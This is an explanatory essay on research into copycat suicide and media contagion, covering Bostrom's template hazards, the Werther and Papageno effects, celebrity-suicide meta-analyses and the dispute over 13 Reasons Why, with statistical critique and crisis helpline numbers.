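# Copycat suicide, mass-shooting contagion and what they show about harmful examples

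## Template hazards and the question of harmful examples

Copycat suicide is suicide in imitation of another, usually one that the person learned of through the news, a film or a book. Sociologists have tried to measure it since the 1970s, and criminologists have since asked whether mass shootings spread in a similar way. Both lines of research bear on one question: can publishing a true account of a harmful act cause more such acts, even if the account teaches nobody how to do it? (Anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, at any hour.)

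An editor who cuts the technical detail from a story deals with one danger, but the story still shows a person, an act and its consequences, and some readers may see themselves in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this second danger a "template hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011), but said little more about it.

### Bostrom's six modes

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He excludes false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. His paper catalogues kinds of harm but does not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. The catalogue can therefore include kinds of harm that no one has measured.

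He sorts the hazards first by the form in which information travels. A data hazard comes from specific detail, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard doesn't depend on such detail, because the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough to guide someone with the right training. An attention hazard can arise from facts already in print. A person who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and experts who worry in public about one class of weapon narrow the search.

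Signaling hazards come from what a communication reveals about its sender. Bostrom's example is the serious academic who avoids a subject because cranks like it, so an important subject may go unstudied. Evocation hazards come from how something is described, since a vivid description can set off psychological processes that a dry account of the same event would not.

The sixth mode is the template hazard. Bostrom defines it in one sentence, as the risk created when presenting a template "enables distinctive modes of information transfer". This is close to circular, because it defines a mode of transfer by the modes of transfer it enables, and it leaves "template" undefined. His examples are more helpful. A competitor may be able to replicate a firm's processes or organisational structure. A person may shape his own character by emulating someone else, sometimes without noticing, so a bad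 role model can pose a template hazard.

A news report of a killing already fits several of Bostrom's other five categories, since it conveys an idea, draws attention to it, and may also supply data and describe the killing vividly. On the most charitable reading of his cases, a template adds a whole pattern, often with a person in it, which others can take up without first extracting any particular fact. For public acts of harm, it is useful to distinguish examples from instructions. An example is a publicised instance of an act, with its actor, story and outcome, whether or not it explains how the act is done. Instructions make a person more able to carry out an act he is already considering.

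Others who adopted Bostrom's vocabulary have not always included template hazards. An explainer from the research group Convergence Analysis describes data, idea and attention hazards but omits template hazards. Its author thinks that people mostly apply the concept of information hazards to large-scale and technological risks, and that it is most useful there. The author also sensibly proposes calling true information a "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to think it risky. By that standard, whether harmful examples deserve the full label depends on evidence, and Bostrom offers some a dozen pages after his definition.

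### The Werther effect

He presents the evidence under a different heading, the "role model hazard", which he defines as the risk that "we can be corrupted and deformed by exposure to bad role models". This is the template hazard again, classified by its effect instead of its form. His first examples, a writer who reads too much trash and children with delinquent friends, are mild. His next is the Werther effect, which he says takes its name from "the wave of suicides among young men which swept Europe" after Goethe published a novel in 1774. He adds that several studies have corroborated a link between media reports of high-profile suicides and later imitation, and lists three in a footnote, from 1982, 1992 and 1996.

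Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* is about a young man who loves a woman promised to someone else and takes his own life. The book became a sensation. Readers wore the hero's blue tailcoat and yellow waistcoat, and several cities banned the book for fear that readers would also copy his death. Goethe came to believe that some of them had done so.

The evidence for a wave is poor. No reliable suicide counts survive from the period, so nobody can check whether the total rose. In *The ‘Werther Effect’ of Goethe’s Werther*, the communication researcher Manina Mestas (2023) searched digitised German, Austrian and Swiss newspapers from 1774 onwards. Her search returned 7,473 articles, of which twelve described a specific suicide in imitation of the novel. These added eight cases to those earlier writers had collected, but seven of the eight date from 1835 or later, decades after the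 epidemic supposedly broke out in the 1770s.

Articles warning of a Werther epidemic were far more common than articles documenting one. Within months of the novel's publication, one newspaper expressed fear of the likely consequences, and in 1783 a sceptic remarked that the predicted deaths had not occurred. But some deaths may have gone unreported. In 1777, one paper reported a single death and said it was withholding others out of regard for the bereaved. Mestas concludes that the novel probably prompted some imitative suicides, but leaves open whether they amount to an epidemic.

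Even the individual cases are weak evidence of the novel's influence. Reporters usually blamed it because a copy lay near the body or a note mentioned it. Pessimists Archive's *The 1774 Novel Blamed for Youth Suicide* points out that many young people owned the book. If one in ten young readers had a copy, then about one in ten of the young readers who died would have had one too, even if the book had no influence. A mention in a note is better evidence, but a person may use a famous story to describe a decision they have already made.

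The sociologist David Phillips coined the term "Werther effect" in 1974, in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*. He wrote that "widespread imitation of Werther's suicide was never conclusively demonstrated", but used the name for an effect he could measure. He found that suicides in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 1968 rose just after newspapers publicised a suicide. They rose further when the coverage was heavier, and the rise was mostly confined to the area where the story ran.

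Bostrom's footnote instead cites a later paper by Phillips, from 1982, which claimed that suicides in television soap operas set off real suicides and fatal single-vehicle crashes. Kessler and Stipp (1984) reexamined his data and found that he had taken the episode dates from newspaper summaries and got eight of the thirteen wrong, which invalidated his comparison of deaths before and after the episodes. They corrected the dates, added episodes he had missed, analyzed deaths by day instead of in longer blocks, and found no link. The journal that ran Phillips's paper published their correction 27 years before Bostrom's paper appeared. The footnote's other two sources, a test of the Werther effect by Jonas and a study of Japan by Steven Stack, are separate studies and are not affected by the error.

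Bostrom restricts information hazards to true information, but the evidence also includes fiction, namely a novel and a soap opera. The distinction probably matters, because *Suicide in the media* (2005), a quantitative review of research on real cases, reports that earlier reviewers had found imitation more readily after true stories than after invented ones. Bostrom's claim may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from studies of news.

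### The argument in four premises

To get from those studies to a general warning about harmful examples takes four steps.

1. Similar acts rise after publicity about one.
2. The publicity causes the rise.
3. The example does so apart from any instructions in the story.
4. The finding carries over to other harms and other media.

The first premise has a lot of support, but also more dissent than Bostrom's one line suggests. Pirkis (2018), in *Suicide and the news and information media*, reviewed 56 studies of newspaper reports. The vast majority pointed to an association between the reports and suicide, and heavier coverage went with a larger rise. The evidence on television is more mixed. Kessler, Downey and Stipp (1989) examined every suicide story on American network news from 1973 to 1984 and found no reliable association with adult suicides in any part of that period. Among teenagers,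 they found that suicides rose after these stories up to 1980 but fell after them in later years.

Some of this disagreement may come from crude measurement. *Are News Reports of Suicide Contagious?* objected that the American evidence rested largely on national figures from before 1980 and on proxies for the stories people saw. It instead followed local coverage in six cities for four months of 1993, and found that local television coverage of suicide was associated with more suicides among people under 25. Meta-analyses have since pooled the research on celebrity deaths.

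Suicides can rise after publicity without the publicity causing the rise. Of the 56 newspaper studies, 42 are ecological, meaning they compare totals for a whole population without data on whether the people who died had seen the story. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984) extended Phillips's data to 1977 and found the same rise, but offered a different explanation. Suicides tend to increase in an economic downturn, and more prominent people may also take their own lives in those years. If so, suicides would rise after headlines even if nobody read them. Phillips's geographical result counts against this explanation, since a national recession would not stop at the edge of a newspaper's circulation area, but it does not rule out every common cause.

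Bostrom's category depends most on the third premise. If publicity raised suicides only by telling people about a means, the data hazard and the attention hazard would explain the whole effect, leaving nothing for the template hazard to explain. News stories rarely let researchers separate these effects, because the same report tends to describe the person, the act and some of the method. Lutter, Roex and Tisch, in *Anomie or Imitation?*, name anomie, a state in which shared norms lose their influence, as the other prominent explanation of the Werther effect. On that account, which requires neither example nor instructions, a celebrity's death unsettles the public, and some people die who never took the celebrity as a model.

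One early result is a reason not to assume the fourth premise. In *The Effect of Publicized Mass Murders and Murder-Suicides on Lethal Violence, 1968-1980*, Stack compared television coverage of such killings with later deaths. Suicides went up, but lethal aggression towards others showed no relation to the coverage, although simple copying of a murder should appear there. A single short study of coverage half a century old is weak evidence, but it does mean that mass killing needs evidence of its own.

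### Rate ratios, excess deaths and confidence intervals

Nearly all of this research compares what happened after publicity with what would have happened without it. *The impact of suicide in television movies* (1986), for example, counted suicide attempts by teenagers in greater New York in the two weeks before and the two weeks after each of four television films. The average rose from 14 before the films to 22 after.

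Dividing 22 by 14 gives a rate ratio of about 1.57, or 57% more attempts than before. A ratio of 1 would mean no change, and a ratio below 1 a fall. Subtracting instead of dividing gives the excess, here 8 attempts per film; when researchers do the same with deaths they speak of excess deaths. (The counts are small and the journal later printed an erratum, so the figures are worth more as arithmetic than as evidence.)

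Both measures depend on the expected number, which researchers have to estimate. The New York comparison used the two weeks before. Other researchers use the same month in earlier years, or a statistical model that allows for season and long-term trend. If the estimate is too low, the ratio and the excess are both too high.

Counts also vary by chance, and a confidence interval shows by how much. Suppose researchers expect 100 suicides in a month and count 113. The rate ratio is 1.13, but monthly totals of that size typically vary by about ten by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.93 to 1.36, so the data are consistent with a small fall, no change or a substantial rise. (Strictly, the 95% means that if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value.) If the researchers instead expected 1,000 suicides and counted 1,130,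 the ratio would be the same, but the interval would narrow to roughly 1.06 to 1.20. It would no longer include 1, so chance alone would be a poor explanation. Counting more deaths would not correct a bias in the expected number.

The same ratio can therefore represent many deaths or a change too small to detect, depending on how common the event is. If researchers expect 1,000 suicides in a country in a month, a ratio of 1.13 means 130 excess deaths. If they expect ten events in a month, it means about one extra, too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. Suicides are common enough for a modest rise to show up in national statistics, but mass shootings are too rare.

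## Suicides after publicised deaths: how large the increase is

The 1974 paper that named the Werther effect also set the pattern for measuring it. Phillips took the suicides that reached the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967 and looked up how many people in the United States took their own lives in the month after each story. To estimate how many deaths there would have been without the story, he averaged the same calendar month in the year before and the year after. In early November 1965, for example, the newspaper put two suicides on its front page. The country had recorded 1,639 suicides in November 1964 and went on to record 1,665 in November 1966, an average of 1,652. The count for November 1965 was 1,710, so the excess was 58. (Readers whom this subject distresses can reach Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or call or text 988 in the United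 States and Canada, day or night.)

Comparing November with November removes the effect of the seasons, and averaging the years on either side removes any steady trend. If a story ran after the 23rd of a month, Phillips used the following month instead, because he assumed that imitation lasts about two weeks. That gave him 35 stories spread over 33 months. Suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of those months and fell short in seven, a split that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand tries.

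The rise was consistent but small. Phillips's table shows a total of about 1,300 more suicides than the nearly 50,000 expected, an increase of 2.6%. Marilyn Monroe's death in August 1962 accounts for about 15% of that excess. American suicides that month were 12% above the expected number, the largest rise in the table.

Phillips measured how heavily the press had covered each story by counting the days it spent on the front page of the *New York Daily News*, then the country's best-selling daily. The average excess was 25 deaths for stories that never appeared there, 29 for those that appeared for one day, 35 for two days, 83 for three and 198 for four. An effect of publicity would produce this order, but the three-day group contains two stories and the four-day group only Monroe's, so the steep part of the increase depends on three stories.

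Phillips also tested the nineteenth-century sociologist Émile Durkheim's argument that suggestion at most hastens suicides that would have happened anyway. If it hastened them by a few weeks, a dip should follow each rise, and Phillips found none. His data can't rule out that some people would have died a year or more later. The psychologist James Hittner reanalysed the data from two classic articles on the Werther effect with a different outcome measure and found only partial support for the effect.

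### The 2020 meta-analysis

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled the 31 usable studies from more than 150 that had been published on media reports and suicide. Each compared suicides in a whole population before and after news or other factual reports, with a follow-up of no more than two months. The review excluded studies of fiction and of suicide methods that were new to a region.

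They then graded each study for risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design distorted its result. No study was rated low risk. The main analyses use only the twenty rated moderate risk. The team later added the eleven rated serious risk to see whether the results changed.

| Comparison | Main analysis: rate ratio (95% interval) | With weaker studies added |
|---|---|---|
| All suicides after a celebrity's suicide | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18), 14 studies | 1.10 (1.06 to 1.14), 20 studies |
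| Suicides by the method the celebrity used, where reports gave it | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44), 11 studies | 1.32 (1.19 to 1.47), 12 studies |
| All suicides, for each additional article about suicide of any kind | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008), 5 studies | 1.002 (0.999 to 1.005), 9 studies |

The bottom row does not show that ordinary coverage is harmless. Its ratio is the change per article, usually on the following day, whereas the two celebrity ratios compare a month or so with the story against a period without it. If the effect compounds, twenty additional articles would multiply suicides by about 1.04, or by anything from 0.94 to 1.17 using the ends of the main interval. The data are therefore consistent with no effect, but also with one as large as the effect of a celebrity's death. Four of the five studies come from Taiwan and Hong Kong, and all of them combine many kinds of stories, some of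 which may protect readers. Nobody has shown an effect of general reporting, and counting articles is a poor way to find one.

The celebrity result has a different problem because the findings vary widely between studies. I², the share of this variation that chance can't account for, was 83.5%, and a value around 75% counts as high. The ratios run from 1.05, in a Japanese study of 109 deaths, to 2.34, in a South Korean study with a very wide interval. All fourteen are above 1, so the studies differ much more in the size of the rise than in its direction. This makes 1.13 a fair average, but a poor prediction of the rise after any particular death.

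Some of the disagreement may come from who died. Studies of entertainers gave a pooled ratio of 1.17 (1.12 to 1.23), and the other studies gave 1.08 (1.04 to 1.12). People may imitate entertainers more than politicians or athletes, but this comparison can't establish that, because the two groups of studies also differed in how many celebrities each study covered. All six entertainer studies looked at one famous person each. Seven of the other eight pooled several celebrities of mixed kinds, possibly including entertainers, and the eighth looked at a hotel owner in Austria. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues compared studies of one celebrity with studies of several, they got the same two ratios, 1.17 and 1.08.

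The difference could therefore reflect how researchers choose their cases. A researcher who writes a paper about one death has usually picked one that shocked the country, while a list of several dozen celebrities will include people most of the public had barely heard of. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues argue that the average may understate the increase after the death of someone everybody knows, because some studies included regional politicians of doubtful fame.

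There are also signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish positive results more often than null ones. Small studies are imprecise, so their estimates should scatter on both sides of the average. Here the small studies with weak or null results seemed to be missing, and Egger's test, a standard check for this kind of imbalance, was significant (P = 0.01). The imbalance can have other causes, but if there are unpublished null results, 1.13 is too high. The same test found no clear problem with the figures for the reported method or for general reporting.

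Three of the fourteen studies examined suicides after the death of the American actor Robin Williams, each in a different country. When the team kept only the best of the three, the ratio fell from 1.13 to 1.10 (1.06 to 1.15). Adding the studies at serious risk of bias also brought it to 1.10. A rise of about 10% is therefore a safer summary than 13%, and the missing studies could lower it further. I² was still 61.8% with two of the three Williams studies removed, so much of the disagreement between studies has some other source.

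### Why an earlier review found an effect only 36% of the time

Fifteen years earlier, Steven Stack's *Suicide in the media* had compiled 419 findings from 55 studies, and only 36% of the findings showed a Werther effect. From that figure alone, a reader might reasonably conclude that the effect doesn't exist, or exists only in special cases.

Unlike the other review, Stack's recorded only whether each finding showed an increase, not how large it was. This method counts a small study that misses a real effect as evidence against the effect. If publicity raises suicides by 13%, researchers who would expect 100 deaths without it need to count about 120 for a statistically significant result, which would happen only about a quarter of the time. Researchers who would expect 1,000 deaths would detect the rise almost every time. A set of mostly small studies could therefore produce a score near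 36% even if the effect were the same everywhere.

Stack's total also mixed celebrities with everybody else. In a logistic regression, the odds of showing an effect were 5.27 times as high for findings about entertainers or political celebrities as for other findings, and 79% lower for findings about television. The differences in probability are smaller. The celebrity result fits quite well with the later meta-analysis, which found a clear effect after celebrity deaths but no detectable effect of coverage in general. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues fairly criticise the review for lacking clear inclusion rules, quality grading and any safeguard against counting the same data twice. Still, Stack's low total is a useful reminder that the pooled estimate comes from a selected part of a literature in which many researchers looked for the effect and didn't find it.

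### Deaths in total and deaths by the reported method

A ratio of 1.30 for the reported method can mean fewer extra deaths than a ratio of 1.13 for all suicides, because it applies to a smaller number of deaths. If a country has 1,000 suicides in an ordinary month, and 300 are by the method later reported in news of a celebrity's suicide, a ratio of 1.13 for all suicides means 130 extra deaths. A ratio of 1.30 for the reported method means 90 extra deaths by that method. The other 40 extra deaths are by other methods, which rise from 700 to 740, or by just under 6%.

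How the extra deaths divide between the publicised method and others depends on how common that method already was. If it accounted for 500 of this country's 1,000 suicides, a 30% rise would mean 150 extra deaths by that method. The total would rise by only 130, so deaths by other methods would have to fall by 20. The natural explanation would be that some people who would have died by another method used the publicised one instead. If the method's share is above about 43% (0.13 ÷ 0.30), the two ratios can both hold only if deaths by other methods fall.

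Switching is also possible below 43%, because the arithmetic shows only the net change. Some of the 90 people who died in the first example might otherwise have used another method, with new deaths by other methods hiding the resulting fall.

The arithmetic is also rough because the two ratios come from different sets of studies. Ten studies contributed to both, four only to the total and one only to the method figure. The celebrities in these studies used different methods, which were common in some of the countries and rare in others. The crossover also depends on where the true values lie within the intervals. With the lowest plausible rise in the total (8%) and the highest for the method (44%), it comes at a share of 18%. With 18% for both, it comes at 100%, and no switching need occur. A better test is a single country where the same researchers counted total suicides and suicides by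 the method over the same months.

### The United States after August 2014

Robin Williams died by suicide on 11 August 2014. In *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018) fitted a statistical model to monthly US suicide counts from January 1999 to July 2014. The model included the yearly cycle and the upward trend, and they used it to forecast how many suicides to expect from August to December 2014 if the earlier pattern had continued.

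| 2014 | Observed | Expected | Excess | Excess per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 4,003 | 3,586 | 417 | 20 |
| September | 4,031 | 3,445 | 586 | 20 |
| October | 3,788 | 3,434 | 354 | 11 |
| November | 3,476 | 3,195 | 281 | 9 |
| December | 3,392 | 3,188 | 204 | 7 |

Over the five months, 18,690 people died by suicide, 1,841 more than the 16,849 expected. Fink and colleagues report a rise of 9.85%, but they divided the excess by the observed deaths. Dividing by the expected deaths, as in the rest of this literature, gives 10.9%. The rise in the first two months alone was about 14%, the figure the meta-analysis used.

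*Is the narrative the message?*, a 2022 study of newspaper reports, found that the association between reports and suicides seemed to strengthen by the fourth week after publication. The paper notes that this might be chance, but that the American excess in 2014 was also larger in September than in August. However, Williams died on 11 August, which left only three weeks of that month. If all of August's excess fell on or after that date, as the last column assumes, the excess per day was about the same in both months and then declined.

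Deaths by the reported method account for most of the rise. The model predicted 4,194 over the five months, but there were 5,547, which is 32% more. Deaths by all other methods rose by 3.1%. Because they didn't fall, there is no sign of net switching between methods. None should appear, since the reported method's expected share was about 25%, well below the crossover. The pooled ratios would have predicted both figures fairly well. This shows that both ratios can hold in the same place, but it doesn't independently confirm them, because this study was included in the pool.

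The evidence that people imitated someone like themselves is weaker than Fink and colleagues suggest. They point out that the excess was greatest among men and people close to Williams's age. Men did account for most of the excess deaths, but they account for most suicides in any month, and the rise above the expected number was similar for men (10.7%) and women (10.0%). The rise was largest among people aged 12 to 19, at 21%, followed by those aged 30 to 44, at 15%. Among people aged 60 and over, Williams's age group, it was 8.6%.

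It is harder to tell when the effect ended. Monthly suicides stayed near the top of the model's forecast range throughout 2015, more than a year after the death. Some of the effect may have lasted, or American suicides may have begun to climb faster for other reasons, which would also explain some of the excess in late 2014. As a check, Fink and colleagues ran the same model on the last five months of 2013, and it forecast them well. This suggests that the model was sound, but the check could not detect a change that began in 2014.

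The estimated increase depends heavily on the baseline. Phillips's old method, averaging August 2013 with August 2015, would have put the expected number of suicides for August 2014 at 3,746 instead of 3,586, because the average includes the high count from 2015. The August excess would then have been 257 deaths instead of 417. If publicity has effects that last a year, Phillips's figures for the 1950s and 1960s are too low for the same reason.

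Fink and colleagues linked the rise to how newspapers and broadcasters covered the death, citing headlines and a press conference. Carmichael and Whitley (2019) note in *Media coverage of Robin Williams’ suicide in the United States* that Fink and colleagues had not analysed the coverage systematically, so the suicide counts can't show which of its features mattered.

### Newer estimates and a failed replication

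In an American study, *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024) modelled suicidal thoughts as spreading from person to person, much like an infection. They fitted the model to the months after Williams's death and to June 2018, when the designer Kate Spade and the chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain died three days apart. Both times, the estimated rate of spread rose sharply and then subsided, and suicidal thinking in the general population was higher for a while. Because the model assumes contagion, it can estimate how much contagion would be needed to produce the deaths that followed, but it can't show whether contagion produced them.

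In *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, Domaradzki (2021) reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority pointed to a causal relationship between reporting and suicide rates. He did not pool their results into a new estimate. Before-and-after comparisons alone also cannot support a causal claim.

The most instructive newer study found no statistically significant increase in suicides in England and Wales after Williams's death, although suicides had risen in the United States, Canada and Australia. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* (Pitman, Fink and Whitley, 2021) used the same kind of model as the earlier studies. Two of the three researchers had worked on the North American studies, so they were unlikely to be hostile to the idea of an increase. They expected 1,949 suicides from August to December 2014 and counted 2,051, which is 5% more.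 Only October was clearly above its forecast, and there had been a similar spike the previous October.

Pitman and colleagues offer several explanations, all of which they admit are speculative. Williams may have mattered less to British audiences, since one of his biggest films, *Mrs Doubtfire*, took $0.55 per head of population in the United Kingdom against $0.84 in the United States and Canada. British reporting may have been more restrained, although journalists criticised it harshly at the time and nobody had measured how restrained it was. Middle-aged men may have had better access to help through the health service and charities such as Samaritans, and people aged 40 to 49 were the only age group with fewer deaths than expected. Some suicides may have been missed because coroners were increasingly using narrative verdicts, which describe a death without classing it as suicide.

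Another possibility is that the rise was real and about half the size of the American one. A 5% rise would be at the bottom of the range reported in studies of celebrity suicides. The paper also tested whether its model's forecast left only random errors, as a good forecast should. The test gave a P value of 0.0001, which would normally mean that the errors were not random, although Pitman and colleagues read it as a pass. The value may be a misprint, but until someone reruns the analysis, the British figure should have wider margins of error than the paper gives it.

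## How the content of a story changes its effect

The pooled figure for celebrity deaths, a rise of roughly 10% to 13%, lumps together every kind of coverage. If any story about suicide does harm in proportion to its audience, the only remedy is silence. If the harm depends on what happens in the story, editors have other choices, and some stories might even save lives. Researchers have come at this from both ends, with a television drama that suicide-prevention groups condemned and with accounts of people who came through a crisis. (Anyone who finds this hard to read can talk to someone at any hour, on 988 in the United States and Canada or 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.)

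### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why* on 31 March 2017. The series is about a teenage girl who takes her own life and leaves recordings for the people she blames. Critics said that it presented suicide as a way to accomplish something, such as revenge, and objected that it showed the death. Its creators believed that an unpleasant scene would deter viewers. (Netflix eventually deleted it.)

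Earlier research did little to settle who was right. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* found six studies that counted deaths after a fictional suicide. It rated only two of them as having a risk of bias as low as moderate, and both were about this series.

*Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates* (Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues, 2020) compared monthly suicides in the United States before and after the series came out. Among 10- to 17-year-olds, the rate in April 2017 was 29% higher than season and trend predicted, and higher than in any other month of the five years studied. The paper estimated 195 more suicides in this age group from April to December than predicted. It found no significant change among people aged 18 to 29 or 30 to 64.

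A second team's study, *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States With the Release* (Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues, 2019), covered a wider age band, 10 to 19, and used data going back to 1999. Posts about the series on Twitter and Instagram peaked in April and had almost stopped by the end of June, so the researchers looked for an effect from April to June. They found 94 more suicides than expected in this age group, a rise of 13.3% (5.5% to 21.1%), and again no significant rise among older people.

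Both teams expected girls to be more affected, because the main character is a girl. Their estimates for April alone point in opposite directions:

| Rise in April 2017 (95% interval) | Bridge and colleagues, ages 10–17 | Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, ages 10–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sexes | 29% (9% to 53%) | 15% (4% to 25%) |
| Boys | 35% (12% to 64%) | 14% (1% to 27%) |
| Girls | 15% (−11% to 50%) | 27% (6% to 48%) |

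The intervals overlap, so the two sets of results don't strictly contradict each other, but they provide little independent confirmation because both teams counted largely the same deaths.

The two studies also differ on how many of those deaths were unexpected. Bridge and colleagues report 195 excess deaths, of which 137 came after April, leaving 58 in April. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found only 38 that month, although they covered the same ages plus 18- and 19-year-olds. Unless suicides at 18 and 19 were well below normal, the gap must come from the number of deaths each team expected. Bridge and colleagues forecast that number from data ending in February. The other team's baseline included March, when suicides were already unusually high, and this probably raised their expected number for April.

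The margin of error around the 195, from 168 to 222, is also far too narrow. It is the range you get by treating the excess as a simple count of deaths. About 1,350 young people died by suicide in those nine months, and a total of that size varies by about 70 either way by chance alone. Any error in the forecast adds to that uncertainty.

### How the choice of trend changes the answer

Youth suicide in the United States had been rising for about a decade, and the rate among young men aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% from 2016 to 2017. If a forecast misses an accelerating trend, it will be too low, and the difference will be mistaken for an effect of whatever happened at the time. The psychologist Daniel Romer made this objection to the first study. In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020), he fitted a trend that could curve upwards to the same monthly rates, then removed both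 that trend and the tendency of neighbouring months to have similar rates.

The April rise among boys was still there, but March was about as far above the trend, and the series was available for only one day of that month. Romer found no effect over the three months after the release, though the interval printed for that result is not centred on his estimate, so one of the numbers is probably wrong. Among girls he found a smaller rise, which was confined to April and not statistically significant. He thought this rise was more plausible as contagion than the one among boys.

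His method is biased in the opposite direction. He fitted the curve to all 60 months, including the nine after the release. If the series had raised suicides for the rest of the year, the curve would have bent upwards to fit those months, and he would have subtracted part of the effect as trend. Bridge and colleagues avoided this by forecasting only from the months before the release, but they had to assume that the earlier trend would continue. Monthly data from one country can't show which approach was closer to the truth.

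How March is treated matters as much. Netflix began showing a trailer on 1 March, and in *Formal Comment* (2020), Bridge and colleagues argue that Romer should have allowed for a month of advertising aimed at the young. They add that the series also gave boys a model, a male character who attempts suicide. In a reply, *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”* (2020), Romer points out that online searches about suicide did not rise noticeably until 6 April. It would be surprising if a trailer had as large an effect as the series. Netflix made a similar point in AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019), citing spikes among girls in November 2016 and March 2017.

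The comparison groups can't rule out a trend specific to teenage suicide, since such a trend would leave both homicide and adult suicide unchanged. Bridge and colleagues used homicide as a control and found no change, which counts against a general surge in violent death but not against a trend of this kind. The adult results also don't clearly show that there was no effect. Among women aged 20 to 29, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues estimated a 7% rise, with a margin of error that included both zero and the 13% rise they found among teenagers.

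The extra deaths were also by a different method from the one shown on screen, and deaths by the method shown were too rare to analyse. If the series caused the increase, it did so mostly without supplying the method. One would expect this of a harmful example, but the same pattern could also arise by coincidence.

Romer later obtained weekly counts for 2013 to 2018. According to *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where Romer is research director, adolescent suicides rise every spring and drop during the summer holidays, and the apparent effect of the series disappears once the analysis accounts for this pattern. Bridge and colleagues had criticised his first reanalysis for ignoring the seasons, but including them strengthened his case. However, both original studies had also adjusted for season.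 The dispute is now about how closely each model follows the spring rise, and the smooth seasonal curve in the first study may have missed a sharp rise. Romer's conclusion also concerns boys, so the effect on girls is less settled.

The argument has continued in letters. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2024) challenged the weekly analysis in *Letter to the Editor Re*, and Romer's *Letter to the Editor* (2023) rejected the idea that several studies finding harm settle the question. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 articles on the series, cites some evidence of harm from a Canadian study, which found 40 more suicides than expected among people under 30 in Ontario, a rise of 18%. But the series was released on the same date in Canada, so a spring peak in suicides could mislead researchers in both countries.

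Suicides among American teenagers were clearly high in April 2017. The series may have caused tens of those deaths, or none, and the figure of 195 deserves little weight.

### The Papageno effect

The Papageno effect is a fall in suicidal thoughts or suicides after stories of people who came through a crisis. It is named after the birdcatcher in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*, who fears that he has lost the woman he loves and is about to take his own life when three boys remind him of other ways out. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010), an Austrian study, introduced the term and was the first to test the idea on a large scale.

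Domaradzki describes two earlier hints. Suicides among young women fell during a 286-day newspaper stoppage in Detroit, and an Edinburgh television series about a helpline brought the service more clients without an increase in suicide attempts. The stoppage removed every kind of story, so it cannot show how content matters, and the Edinburgh research was one of the four studies of fiction with major methodological limitations.

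The Austrian team collected every article mentioning suicide in the country's 11 largest newspapers in the first half of 2005. They dropped metaphors, passing mentions and reports of suicide bombings, which left 497 articles. Coders checked each article for features that media guidelines call harmful or protective. The team then used a statistical procedure to sort the articles into four classes, based on which features tended to occur together. For each article, they compared the number of suicides in the week starting at publication with the number in the week starting 14 days earlier. They counted only suicides in regions where more than 10% of people would have seen the article.

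Suicides tended to fall after "mastery of crisis" articles, which described people who had been in despair and found a way of coping other than suicidal behaviour. Suicides tended to rise after repeated reports of the same death, and also after articles built around expert opinion or statistics. Imitation alone does not easily explain the rise after statistical articles, because a table of suicide rates gives readers nobody to imitate. Newspapers may run articles based on expert opinion or statistics when suicide is already in the news, or attention to the subject may itself do some harm.

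The associations are weak. The correlation for repeated reporting was 0.12, which accounts for 1% to 2% of the variation. The smallest regions, with about 360,000 people, had only a few suicides a week. Articles published in the same region in the same week also share one outcome, so the 497 articles provide far fewer than 497 independent tests.

*Is the narrative the message?* tested the idea again by following suicides for several weeks after each report. Suicides declined after stories of coping, increased after stories with harmful features, and did not change substantially after stories with neither. If publicity were harmful regardless of content, suicides should have increased after this last group too.

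### Suicidal thoughts and deaths

Researchers can assign stories at random in a trial, whereas newspapers don't publish them at random. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 299 people aged 14 to 19 to watch either a video of an adolescent who overcomes suicidal thoughts by getting help or a video unrelated to mental health. Participants completed questionnaires beforehand, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Because the assignment was random, neither a spring peak nor a long-term trend could produce a difference between the groups.

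Trials of this kind suggest that stories of coping reduce suicidal thoughts. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* (2024) cites a meta-analysis which found that the benefit is clearer for personal stories of recovery than for other prevention messages, and that people already vulnerable to suicidal thoughts benefit most. This second finding is reassuring because vulnerable people are also the most likely to be harmed by a bad example. However, *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* notes that the early trials recruited from the general public or online. It tested these stories with psychiatric patients, who are at much higher risk.

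Stories can't be neatly divided into good and bad, because viewers respond to the same story differently. Romer and colleagues surveyed people aged 18 to 29 before and after the second season of *13 Reasons Why*. Those who watched to the end had a lower risk of suicide afterwards than those who stopped partway or never watched, and those who stopped partway were especially likely to get worse. They may have missed the part that helps, but people who already felt worse may also have been quicker to stop watching. A survey can't separate these explanations.

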